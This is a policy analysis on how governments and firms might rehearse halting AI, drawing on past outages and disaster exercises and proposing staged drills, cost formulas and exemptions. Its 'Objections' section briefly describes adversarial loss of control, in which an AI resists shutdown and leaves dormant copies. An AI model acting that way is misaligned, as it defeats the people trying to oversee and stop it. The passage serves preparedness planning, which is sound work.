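The delay tested whether a company's leaders would voluntarily slow down. It didn't test whether engineers could interrupt a training run already under way, resume it without damage, or prove to an outsider that it had stopped. It also didn't test whether several competitors would stop together, which is probably the hardest part of a general training halt.

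### Why a general halt would do more harm

The Italian and outage figures are best read as minimum estimates, because most people had a workaround. Italian programmers still had Copilot. Even on 3 September 2026, when some Gemini users reported problems, Google had not confirmed any widespread failure. A general halt would remove rival services too, leaving only people and older software as fallbacks.

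The 6.4 percent loss in Italy is an average over all the developers in the study, including those who never used ChatGPT, so it can understate the loss among users who found no substitute. If, for illustration, a quarter of the developers used ChatGPT and half of those users found a substitute, the entire loss would come from one developer in eight, whose productivity would have fallen by an average of about 51 percent (6.4 divided by 0.125). If the substitutes had also been unavailable, the average loss across all developers could have been twice as large.

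The interruptions were also short enough for many people to postpone their work. A programmer who loses a coding agent in the morning can answer email and write the code after lunch, so the day's output may hardly change. Over three weeks the postponed work would pile up, and some of it, such as diagnosing a patient, could not wait that long.

A sudden outage may look worse than an announced halt in one respect, though, because people have no time to prepare or get used to the fallback, as Vermont's doctors eventually did. Multiplying the first hour's disruption by the number of hours in a month therefore wouldn't give a reliable estimate for a month-long halt. The Italian studies can't show how quickly people would adapt either, because so many people in Italy were trying to regain access to ChatGPT.

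Italy blocked ChatGPT less than five months after its release, so its users had been doing their jobs without it the previous autumn. Many organisations have since redesigned work around AI, and some have hired people who have never done that work without it.

### Data to collect in the next outage

Providers and employers could learn much more from the next outage if they agreed beforehand on what to record. Most of this information would cost very little to collect.

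| Who records it | What they record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The provider that fails | Failed requests by minute, country, product and type of customer | How much service people really lost |
| The provider that fails | Repeated attempts, and traffic in the hours after recovery | Whether waiting users overload the restart |
| Rival providers | Extra traffic, refused requests and remaining capacity | How many people switched, and how many more could have |
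| Employers | Tasks that staff stopped, postponed, moved to another model or did by hand | Which work depends on AI, and which fallback people use |
| Employers | Time and errors per task before, during and after | What the fallback costs |
| Employers | Late or missing work from suppliers | Dependence on AI that the employer did not know about |

As in the Texas power cuts, measurements from before the outage are the most likely to be missing. An employer could time a small sample of ordinary tasks each month, including some in teams that don't use AI. When an outage comes, comparing the teams would help to separate its effects from those of a busy day. The employer should keep measuring for several days afterwards to find out whether staff caught up or the work was lost.

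Researchers also need to separate outages of one provider from outages of several. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a study by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic that does this for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. The same comparison would be useful for hospitals, software companies and call centres. If work slows much more when several providers fail together, rival services have been preventing much of the harm when only one fails.

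Competing companies will not want to show each other their traffic, so a regulator or research institute would have to combine the figures and publish only totals. Providers would also have to report the number of requests affected, not just start and end times. Employers have less reason to take part, and many would probably accept no more than a short questionnaire sent automatically when a large outage begins.

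Employers should also record the restart. Slater-Robins (2026) writes in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that recovery now involves prompts, configurations, identity systems and other companies' APIs, some of which a customer cannot restore by itself. A model can be back online while the customer's own process is still broken, which the provider's status page would not show.

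An organisation can collect the data for the employers' half of the table without waiting for an accident. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking that staff can finish the same task on the fallback, without asking for new access or rebuilding their prompts. If the fallback is another AI model, this is a good rehearsal for one provider's outage. To learn about a general halt, the organisation would need to have some staff finish the task without any model.

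## What each format found and missed across the cases

An organisation can rehearse losing an AI model by removing it from one workflow for a day, or by talking the problem through in an afternoon for much less money. Earlier rehearsals of other shutdowns and disasters give some idea of what the organisation would learn from each format.

| Format | Realism | Cost | Disruption | Failures surfaced | Failures missed |
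|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Low: players of Robot Insurgency had two hours and no machines to operate | Usually low, though FEMA committed over $1.5 million to Hurricane Pam | None: nobody in Hurricane Pam moved a bus or a patient | Hurricane Pam: too few buses and drivers | Crimson Contagion: officials agreed on who was in charge, then disagreed in the later simulation |
| Simulated | Medium: Exercise Cygnus kept people at their usual desks but had to guess how the public would react | Medium to high: Crimson Contagion opened over 35 operations centres | Mostly staff time: Exercise Cygnus took three days | Crimson Contagion: rival briefings and duplicate requests for help | Exercise Cygnus: mass testing and lockdown |
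| Partial-live | High within the part switched off: Facebook isolated real data centres | Low where spare capacity exists: Facebook had already paid for its spare computers | Small but real: Taiwan slowed mobile data for 30 minutes | Google: log-in systems that failed along with a data centre | Facebook: loss of the network linking all its data centres |
| Full-live | High for the loss, low for the surprise: airlines had over two months' notice of Sky Shield in 1961 | Sky Shield: roughly $1 million in 1961 | Sky Shield: 2,900 flights cancelled or delayed in 1961 | Baltic grid test: a generating unit that disconnected unexpectedly | Sky Shield: the full taxiways and stranded passengers of 2001 |

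The full-live exercises found surprisingly little. Sky Shield revealed almost nothing about life without aviation, and nobody lost power during the Baltic grid test. Both sets of organisers had a long time to prepare and were unlikely to go ahead if they expected serious trouble. People with the authority to switch off a whole system tend to do it when problems are least likely, which makes a test at that time the least likely to reveal faults.

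American military bases have held full-live exercises under harsher conditions. MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases* describes these "black start" exercises, in which staff disconnect an entire base from the electricity grid for up to 15 hours. For the country as a whole, this is only a partial-live exercise, since the grid outside stays on. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the exercises, has run them at 33 bases with more than 800,000 people. According to the 104th Fighter Wing, Air Force exercises last 12 hours and take place at peak demand, and organizers tell the date only to those who need to know it.

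In these exercises, backup batteries failed, and telephones and computers went dead. Some generators ran out of fuel, and others turned out to supply only part of a building. Emergency circuits often didn't power the air conditioning, so computer rooms overheated and the machines shut down. In one case, a drop in pressure coincided with a switch resetting, and the fire-suppression system covered a hangar in foam.

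The early exercises cost between $250,000 and $500,000 each, according to testimony to Congress reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2019). Each base had about 24,000 people on average, so the cost was roughly $10 to $20 a person, probably not counting lost work.

### Studies that compare formats

Researchers have rarely tested two formats against each other. The closest comparison comes from Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg, Sweden, which held a tabletop exercise about mass casualties and, about a year later, a simulation with the same types of injury. *Determining surgical surge capacity with a hybrid simulation exercise* (Blimark, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes the simulation. Over four hours on 12 April 2018, the emergency department received 103 people made up to look injured. Staff treated them in real time until they reached an operating theatre or a ward,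 where a card on a whiteboard replaced each person.

The simulation revealed several faults that the tabletop exercise had missed. The department ran short of trolleys because the hospital's plan did not provide for bringing them back from the wards, although at first the hospital seemed to need more of them. Some of the casualties' temporary identity numbers already belonged to real patients, so staff had to create new ones before they could scan anybody. No one had told the staff who sterilise surgical instruments about the emergency. The observers declared some patients on ventilators dead because a few teams had left them unmonitored near the scanners, a mistake that doctors are unlikely to mention in a discussion.

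Trainers had also told staff beforehand to rely on ultrasound and ordinary X-rays, but staff still sent 60 of the 103 casualties for a full trauma scan, probably because that was their usual practice.

This is good evidence that a simulation can find faults that remain after a tabletop exercise. It doesn't show that the simulation was better overall, because the hospital had already used the tabletop findings to correct its plan, and nobody tried the two formats in the opposite order. The simulation also took seven months to plan and involved almost 500 people, and the hospital diverted ambulances and postponed routine scans. Even so, the organisers didn't find the hospital's breaking point, which was one of their aims. The hospital still had operating theatres and intensive care beds free at the end.

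*A method for detailed determination of hospital surge capacity* cites earlier work in which full-scale hospital exercises with live actors cost about ten times as much as a corresponding simulation. The ratio depends on how often an organisation repeats the exercise. In a study cited by *Virtual Reality Simulation for Disaster Preparedness Training in Hospitals*, virtual-reality training initially cost about $98 more per participant than a live drill, but about $115 less when the cost was spread over three years. Cost probably explains why most of the exercises from 2016 to 2019 analysed in *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* were tabletops.

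### Exercises and later performance

There is even less evidence on whether exercises improve the response to a real emergency. In the best-known study, *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed health staff who had responded when a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017. That March, health services in Greater Manchester had held a tabletop exercise called Elsa and, a week later, a real-time simulation called Socrates. Five of the 13 respondents who had attended Elsa (38 percent) said that it had made a difference to their response, compared with 24 of the 28 who had attended Socrates (86 percent).

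The gap probably exaggerates the advantage of simulation. Elsa was mainly for commanders, whereas Socrates also let staff practise managing casualties. Of the eight people who attended both, three credited Elsa and five credited Socrates. All of them were volunteers who answered at least two and a half months after the attack. Staff who had attended an exercise felt better trained than those who had not, but they rated their own performance about the same and were no clearer about their roles.

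The interviews are more convincing because people described particular decisions. One interviewee had learned from the exercises to leave space in the operating theatres for head injuries, and did so that night. Another said staff had fixed basic problems with the blood supply before the attack. Skryabina and colleagues call their results "strong objective evidence", which is too generous for a survey of people's opinions.

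Most other research is weaker. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of tabletop exercises. Ten measured participants' reactions and ten measured learning, but only two measured later behaviour and three measured results for an organisation or health system. Only the Manchester study followed people into a real disaster, and the scenario the review gives for that study comes from Socrates, which Skryabina and colleagues do not class as a tabletop exercise. The review therefore contains hardly any evidence that discussion alone improves a real response.

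*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, ten of which described a single exercise. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of its quality criteria. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) covered a larger programme, but also relied partly on participants' self-evaluations, from 31 exercises across the United States.

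Assessors can measure performance directly, at least within an exercise. In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, four Swiss hospital pharmacies each went through two simulations at least four months apart. They completed 69 percent of the expected actions the first time and 84 percent the second, and the time they took to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to five. But the study had no comparison group, and three of the pharmacies wrote disaster plans after the first simulation. Those plans may have helped as much as the practice did, and a tabletop exercise might also have prompted the pharmacies to write them.

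### Notice and length

Advance notice mostly hides faults that people can work around for a day, for example by rebooking passengers or calling in colleagues, but it does little to hide a fault that nobody knows about. Airlines had weeks of notice before Sky Shield, which hid much of the trouble that the sudden closure of 2001 caused. In Gothenburg, staff were standing by for the simulation, but the duplicate identity numbers still held up the scanners.

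Fort Stewart, an army base in Georgia, used both approaches. For about a year before its black start exercise, it cut power to one circuit on the base and one at nearby Hunter Army Airfield during each month's scheduled exercise, and fixed the generator problems it found, according to the U.S. Army (2026). For the black start exercise, it cut power to the whole base at 8:30 a.m. on 8 April 2026. Organisations there had known the month but not the day.

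Long exercises can find faults that short ones cannot, such as the Vermont hospital's offline patient information running out after a few days. But some serious faults, such as the Vermont interns' unfamiliarity with paper orders or Facebook's loss of remote access, appear almost immediately.

An exercise has to last longer than the backups that keep work going if it is to show what happens when they run out. A backup battery may last minutes, a tank of diesel hours, a copy of the appointment list days, and a tired night shift perhaps a few weeks. Planners can list these limits and decide which are practical to reach in a live exercise. They can cover the rest in a discussion, where the facilitator can skip ahead a week. The Marine Corps Gazette (2022) makes this point about tabletop exercises for military bases, but notes that they produce useful findings only if someone has already identified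 the electrical or communications arrangements to ask about.

### Owners, compulsion and repairs

A single owner should find it easier to repair faults than several organisations would, and the cases of Facebook and the divided Texan power industry fit this. But the Baltic grid's three national operators managed the work because they shared a plan and eventually a fixed date.

In May 2016, police in Manchester took part in Exercise Winchester Accord, a mock attack by gunmen and suicide bombers at the Trafford Centre. The force duty officer, the inspector who takes initial command in an emergency, was overwhelmed. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'* (2022) reported that a government inspector warned an assistant chief constable in 2016 that the problem needed urgent attention. ITV News' *Arena Inquiry* (2021) reported that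 a police inspector in the same exercise refused to let ambulance and fire crews in, which delayed them by 90 minutes. That July, according to The Independent, Exercise Sherman simulated an attack in the room at Manchester Arena where the bomb went off ten months later.

On the night of the bombing, the duty officer was again overburdened and did not tell the other services that he had declared a terrorist attack. Fire crews arrived two hours after the explosion. The officer told the public inquiry that he had deliberately withheld the declaration because he feared the other services would not send their crews in, but the inquiry's chair concluded that he had been overburdened and had overlooked it. Greater Manchester Police later admitted that it had not acted on what it learned from previous exercises. The force alone was responsible for this problem, so divided responsibility cannot explain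 why it did not act. Facebook's frequent tests made a known fault much harder to ignore.

Compelling organisations to hold exercises can work if the law is specific. Since 2021, Congress has required each military branch to hold at least five black start exercises a year, and the requirement now runs until 2032. England's health service tells hospitals to hold a tabletop exercise every year and a live one every three years. Swedish law requires emergency hospitals to have a plan and a certain readiness, but Blimark and colleagues report that few have ever exercised the plan. Google's programme, by contrast, began with willing teams and still found serious faults. But compelling the public to take part, as in Operation Alert, distorts the behaviour that the exercise is meant to reveal.

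Repairs seem to matter more than any of these conditions. On the same night in Manchester, the hospitals benefited from having fixed earlier problems, while the police repeated a problem they had not fixed. Facebook fits this pattern less well, because years of repairs did not protect it from the 2021 outage. It is uncertain how many repairs follow even the black start exercises. In September 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general began to examine whether bases in the Indo-Pacific region had made their repairs, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2025).

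### Whether more realism is always better

Robert McMahon, the Pentagon official who testified about the black start exercises, thought that no number of tabletop exercises could replace cutting the power. For him, the most important lesson was how little senior leaders, including himself, had understood what would happen. The foam in the hangar and the Meta program that switched itself off too early support his view, because nobody suspected either problem and so no facilitator could have asked about it.

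Supporters also argue that a real failure persuades leaders to pay for repairs. The Marine Corps Gazette article, which a Lincoln Laboratory engineer co-wrote, says that a gate that won't open reminds leaders of the problem better than anything else. This is plausible, but Winchester Accord is a strong counterexample. It was much more realistic than a discussion and overwhelmed a real officer in front of colleagues, yet the force did not fix the problem.

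Hurricane Pam shows that a cheap exercise can find the main problem. Sending real buses to New Orleans would have revealed the same shortage of buses and drivers at far greater expense. The best argument for a live exercise is that someone would have had to hire the buses first, and might have left a working contract in place. Fort Stewart likewise fixed some of its generators while preparing for its black start exercise. Part of the value of a live exercise may therefore come from its deadline, and a tabletop exercise could have one too if somebody senior enforced it.

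Actually shutting off a technology can also make the rest of the exercise less realistic. The hospital that switched off its records at 2 a.m. had very few orders to process. A simulation using a busy morning's orders would have better tested whether the fallback could handle the volume, even with the computers on.

A more realistic exercise is worth paying for once cheaper ones have stopped finding new faults and the faults they found have been repaired. The Gothenburg hospital and Fort Stewart both followed roughly that order. In Louisiana in July 2005, officials already knew enough and should have spent any additional money on bus drivers.

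## Which mix of exercises could rehearse halting AI

Nobody seems to have run a series of exercises for halting AI, so any programme has to be inferred from rehearsals of other shutdowns. How far the programme should go beyond discussion depends on how much work relies on AI and how much harm an interruption would do.

### How much work depends on AI

A quarter of American workplaces now use AI, and 28.2 percent expect to use it within six months, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share is above 60 percent in computing and publishing. These figures come from a Census Bureau survey, but *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that the survey put overall use at only 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026.

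Counting businesses understates how many people a halt would affect, because large employers are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* found that in August 2026, 16 percent of American employees used AI at work daily, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 53 percent at least a few times a year. Daily use was 44 percent in technology and 29 percent in finance, but between 8 and 17 percent in most other industries. Managers probably don't know about some of this use, so organisers of an exercise should ask staff as well as managers.

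Dependence on generative AI is broad but still fairly shallow. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that in 80 percent of occupations and 40 percent of job tasks, at least a fifth of workers use it, but in most of those cases fewer than half do. Many workplaces must therefore still have someone who does the same task without AI and could show the others how. Hospitals in Vermont and Michigan relied on such people when their record systems went down, and workplaces will have fewer of them each year.

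Time is the best available measure of what workers would lose without AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked people who had used generative AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. In the second quarter of 2026, the answers added up to 2.17 percent of all hours worked in the United States, up from 1.41 percent in late 2024. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2 percent of employed adults had used it for work that week, and that it had assisted 6.3 percent of all work hours. Work that now takes 6.3 hours would therefore take about 8.5 without AI, roughly a third longer. Averaged over everyone who uses it for work, the loss is about 27 minutes in an eight-hour day.

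Nobody seems to have measured what a day without AI would cost a country, but these answers can be used to make a rough guess. Suppose 160 million people each work eight hours and an hour of work is worth $50. Replacing the time AI saves would take about 28 million extra hours, worth $1.4 billion, or a little under $9 per worker.

Two other estimates are of a similar size. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total benefit to consumers at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The estimate multiplies the average amount Americans said they would want for giving up all AI tools for a month by the number of users. If the $183 billion is an annual sum, as seems most plausible, it comes to about $500 million a day. Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) instead estimates the AI industry's own output, including research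 and training as well as answers to users. A passage quoted in Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* puts that output at about $250 billion for 2025, or $700 million a day. The three figures measure different things and partly overlap, so they can't be added together.

All three figures are probably too low for a general halt. The time survey assumes that workers could do the same job without AI if they had longer, and its top answer is "more than 4" extra hours a week, so it may understate how much the heaviest users depend on AI. It may also miss work that software agents do unsupervised, and it can't measure how one company's delay would hold up others.

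### What a live test would cost

The cost to society of switching off some AI for an exercise is roughly

C = s × h × v × u + R + H,

where s is the share of AI use that the organisers switch off, h is the number of hours, v is the value of all AI use per hour, and u is the part of the lost work that people cannot make up later. R is the cost of restarting. H is the expected harm, meaning the damage from each possible accident multiplied by its probability. Planning and staff time are extra.

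Suppose the organisers switch off 10 percent of AI use for four hours. If v and u are the same as in a full-day general stop, the test costs (0.10 × 4)/(1 × 24), or about 1.7 percent, of what the full-day stop costs, excluding restart costs and harm.

At the illustrative $1.4 billion a day, with half the work made up later, the full day costs $700 million and the test about $12 million. Restarting adds $5 million, and a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $500 million of damage adds an expected $5 million (these numbers are also invented), which brings the test to about $22 million. Restart costs and harm don't shrink in proportion to the size of a test, so they can easily make up half the cost of a small one.

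The other terms also vary. If people get all the value of AI during an eight-hour working day, a four-hour test within those hours covers half the day and costs 5 percent as much as a full stop, instead of 1.7 percent. But people can postpone more of their work during a short stop, which lowers u. The cost may also jump once the share switched off is large enough to overload the fallback.

The table applies the first part of the formula to four tests. All inputs are invented, u is the same for all four, and the results exclude restart costs and harm.

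| Illustrative test | Share of AI use off | Hours | Cost relative to a full day's general stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the country for an afternoon | 10% | 4 | 1.7% |
| One function everywhere for a working day | 5% | 8 | 1.7% |
| One town for 30 days | 0.1% | 720 | 3.0% |
| Nearly everything at night, when an hour is worth a fifth of the average | 80% | 2 | 1.3% |

A month without AI in one town costs less than twice as much as an afternoon without it in a tenth of the country. The true cost of the month would be higher, because people can't postpone work for that long, but long tests are affordable if they are small. The general stop at night looks like the cheapest of the four, though restarting from it would probably cost the most, since every provider would be starting up at once.

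### A staged programme

Published proposals cover parts of such a programme. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends circuit-breakers that would stop AI automatically and reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange, and would have governments protect food, medicine and power supplies against damage from a shutdown. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls for wide-reaching emergency plans that are easy to carry out, and for checks on whether a failure could spread from one system to others. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a kill switch could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan. All three are mainly about preparing for an emergency. The sequence of exercises in the table is an inference from cases such as Google, Fort Stewart and the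 Baltic grid.

| Stage | What stops | Failures it should catch | When to begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Nothing | Unclear authority, broken communication | As soon as the people who control the switches will attend |
| Simulation | AI help with a random sample of tasks | Lost skills, too few staff | When somebody is available to check the sampled work |
| Partial-live stops | AI at one site, then for one function in a company, then in one region | Shared dependencies, local overload, failed restarts at one provider | When staff can do the sampled tasks safely |
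| One function everywhere | The same use of AI at every company | Overload of a national fallback | When loads measured in the regions suggest that the fallback has room |
| Short general stop | All AI use and training that is not exempt, at a quiet hour | Orders that do not arrive, failed restarts across providers | When later exercises have confirmed the earlier repairs |

For the tabletop exercise, the organisers can start from the questions that Feldgoise and colleagues list for officials and turn the answers into a tested directory of who controls each switch and who deputises for that person. This stage costs so little that the organisers have hardly any reason to wait for legislation.

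In a simulation, software picks a sample of tasks, say one in 20, and withholds AI from the people doing them. AI stays on for everything else, and a colleague checks the sampled work before anybody relies on it. This shows whether people can still do the job without AI and how much longer it takes them.

It also provides the numbers needed to predict an overload that the sample itself would not show. For example, ten clerks might process 200 insurance claims a day. With AI, each claim takes 20 minutes, so the work takes 4,000 of the team's 4,800 minutes. Without AI, each claim takes 30 minutes. If the clerks do ten claims by hand, they need only 100 extra minutes and hardly notice. If they do all 200 by hand, they need 6,000 minutes, so 40 claims are left over each day and the backlog after a five-day week is 200 claims, as many as arrive in a day.

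In a **partial-live stop**, participants actually lose access to AI, as do their suppliers where possible. A company could begin with one office, then withdraw AI from a single function, such as programming, across all its offices. Participants must not send their work to colleagues who still have AI. In a regional test, organisers can cut off a different share of users in each town, as in a saturation design, to find the share at which local fallbacks become overloaded.

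At least one small site should go without AI for several weeks, because some backups take that long to run out. Meanwhile, AI companies can interrupt a real training run, save its state, and check that it resumes correctly. This uses up some computing time but doesn't disrupt service to customers.

Customer-service chatbots would be a good choice for an exercise that halts **one function everywhere**, because turning them all off on the same day would send every company's customers to call centres at once. Competitors could agree on the hours of the shutdown, as China's chatbot companies did for the entrance exam. The organisers could raise the share of chatbots turned off in steps, as Uber did in its drills, and hold it at each level long enough to compare the call-centre queues with their predictions.

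A **short general stop** tests whether an order reaches all the providers, their switches work and they can restart together. If held at three in the morning, it would not show whether the country could cope without AI. The organisers would have to limit it to users in the participating countries, because the middle of the night in New York is late afternoon or evening in Tokyo. Providers should bring users back in groups.

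A programme doesn't have to reach the last stage, a general stop. If stopping single functions still reveals serious faults, a general stop would mostly reveal the same faults at greater risk.

### Exemptions, stop conditions and measures of success

Organisers should exempt particular uses of AI, such as sorting emergency calls or checking drug doses, rather than entire organisations. In Texas, every house on a hospital's circuit kept its power, and exempting everything on a hospital's AI account would likewise keep its marketing chatbot running. AI that defends networks against attack probably also needs an exemption. Staff in exempt services can still practise in the simulation stage, where the AI remains available.

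The list will have gaps, as the Texan utilities' lists of critical gas sites did. Participants therefore need a number they can call to have their service restored within minutes, before anyone debates whether they needed it. The organisers also learn from each call about a dependency that nobody had listed.

Internet companies call off a test when their health checks fail, and an AI exercise needs similar written limits. For example, the organisers might restore service if anybody is hurt, if urgent work waits more than an hour, or if a real storm or cyberattack begins. They should also time a restoration on a small group beforehand. The person who decides whether to stop should have no stake in finishing the exercise.

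An uneventful day is a poor measure of success, since it may only mean that the test was too easy. Better measures are:

- how long it took from the order until an outside observer confirmed that the last system on the list had stopped;
- how much of the targeted AI use really stopped, and how much moved to other models;
- how far the backlog differed from the organisers' written prediction;
- how many faults were new, and how many had appeared in an earlier exercise;
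- how many repairs passed a repeat test by their deadline.

A programme has failed if its exercises keep finding the same faults, even if they run smoothly. If the predictions are consistently too optimistic, the organisers should find out why before switching off a larger share.

### The securities industry's Saturday test

A whole industry can rehearse together, as American securities firms do every year. Since 2003 their trade association, SIFMA, has led a test in which firms connect to exchanges and payment systems from their backup sites and send invented orders. The 2026 test ran from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. on Saturday 24 October, according to SIFMA's *Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test*, and firms paid no fee. Preparations began in July. Participants received their scripts in mid-September and could attend three coordination calls and practise beforehand.

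SIFMA's *2025 Securities Industry Business Continuity Test* (2026) has the most recent detailed results. On 25 October 2025, about 100 securities firms and more than 80 market organisations made roughly 1,100 connections, and about 98 percent of the test transactions succeeded. The failures came from poor connections, wrong settings, and trouble starting backup systems. SIFMA thought firms could have fixed these problems fairly quickly in a real emergency.

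The test is easier to pass than the 98 percent figure suggests. SIFMA counted a connection as successful even if it had to be repaired during the test, and only one of the two parties had to be working from a backup site. Exchanges that normally run several sites at once did not have to shut one down. Nobody loses a service they are using, so of the four formats, this is a simulated exercise. The fallback is also another set of computers, whereas an AI halt might leave a company with only its staff.

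SIFMA's own test is voluntary, but a compulsory test takes place on the same day under Regulation SCI, the US securities regulator's rules for critical market systems. eCFR's *SCI entity business continuity and disaster recovery plans testing requirements* requires exchanges and other covered organisations to identify the minimum set of members needed to keep markets fair and orderly in an emergency. They must require those members to take part in a test at least every 12 months, and must coordinate the tests across the industry. In 2025 the compulsory part included simulated trading days, according to PostTrade 360's *SIFMA’s annual drill puts market infrastructure to the test*.

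The programme's 2024 test included a simulated auction of government debt (SIFMA, 2024), and on 26 October 2026 SIFMA announced another successful test, with more than 90 entities. SIFMA also runs cyberattack simulations, and the one in November 2025 had several separate events hit the industry at the same time (SIFMA, 2025). The same firms therefore already practise both with their real backup connections and in simulated scenarios.

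An AI version could use the same calendar. On one Saturday a year, companies would send a few hundred invented claims, orders and patient notes through the fallbacks they plan to use without AI, and an organiser they trust would publish only the totals. Each company would need a few employees for a morning, plus some preparation. This exercise would fit between the simulation and the first partial-live stops, because it checks that the fallbacks exist and connect to one another before anybody depends on them.

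### Objections

People who know about a short stop can postpone their work until it ends, so the exercise shows only that they can wait. This criticism applies to the general stop and to any test that lasts an afternoon. The sampled tasks in the simulation stage avoid the problem if staff have to finish them by the usual deadline. Organisers can also announce the month of a partial-live stop but not the day, as Fort Stewart did, and keep a small site off long enough for postponed work to fall due. They can't safely do either for a whole country, so the programme would leave real uncertainty about a long national halt.

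Providers also cannot switch off open-weight models running on users' own computers. This is mostly a practical nuisance when the aim is to learn how people manage without AI, because employers can ask staff to close local models too and check the office computers. It is much more serious when the aim is to learn whether a government could stop AI. Organisers can estimate how much use moves to local models during a stop, as the studies of Italy's ChatGPT block measured interest in ways around it. But a programme that relies on cooperation cannot show that officials could find and stop copies whose owners want to keep them.

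Shutting down a cooperative model also doesn't show whether a resisting one could be stopped. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as when systems interact too quickly for people to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people trying to contain it. Circuit-breakers suit the accidental kind. For the adversarial kind, the framework's measures escalate from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and data centres and, in the worst case, power and factories. Even a contained system might have left dormant copies elsewhere.

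The staged programme prepares mainly for accidents. Tests with a harmless stand-in for an escaped agent would prepare for slightly more, but only for tricks that a human colleague had thought of. The programme also leaves out the loss of networks and power, which would do far more damage than the loss of AI alone.

The exercises might still help indirectly. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. That seems right, and it is probably the best reason to practise living without AI, even if nobody can rehearse a fight with it. But an exercise that goes badly could make leaders hesitate when they ought to act.

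Real stops can also injure people. Exemptions and a quick way to restart the systems reduce the expected harm but can't eliminate it, because somebody may depend on AI without knowing it. A patient whose scan is delayed by a day has not agreed to take part in an experiment. Organisers can justify some risk if the exercise could reveal a fault that no simulation could find and that would hurt many more people in an unplanned outage. They should have to make that case to an independent reviewer with the power to refuse, and again for each larger stop. The general stop would be the hardest to justify, since it adds the least information about how people cope.

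Finally, companies may decline to take part. Securities firms have a reason to volunteer, because each needs its connections to the others to keep working in a crisis. An AI company gains much less from helping its customers learn to do without its product. Customers have more reason to take part, and large ones could require an annual test in their contracts with providers. They could also run the tabletop and simulation stages without asking any provider.

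Rehearsing a stop across several providers would probably require a law. Congress could copy Regulation SCI by requiring only the minimum set of providers, cloud companies and critical customers to take part and letting others join voluntarily. The AI Kill Switch Act would be an obvious place for this requirement. Keeping the results confidential would make companies more willing to take part, but a regulator would need to see them to check that companies had fixed the problems the exercise exposed.
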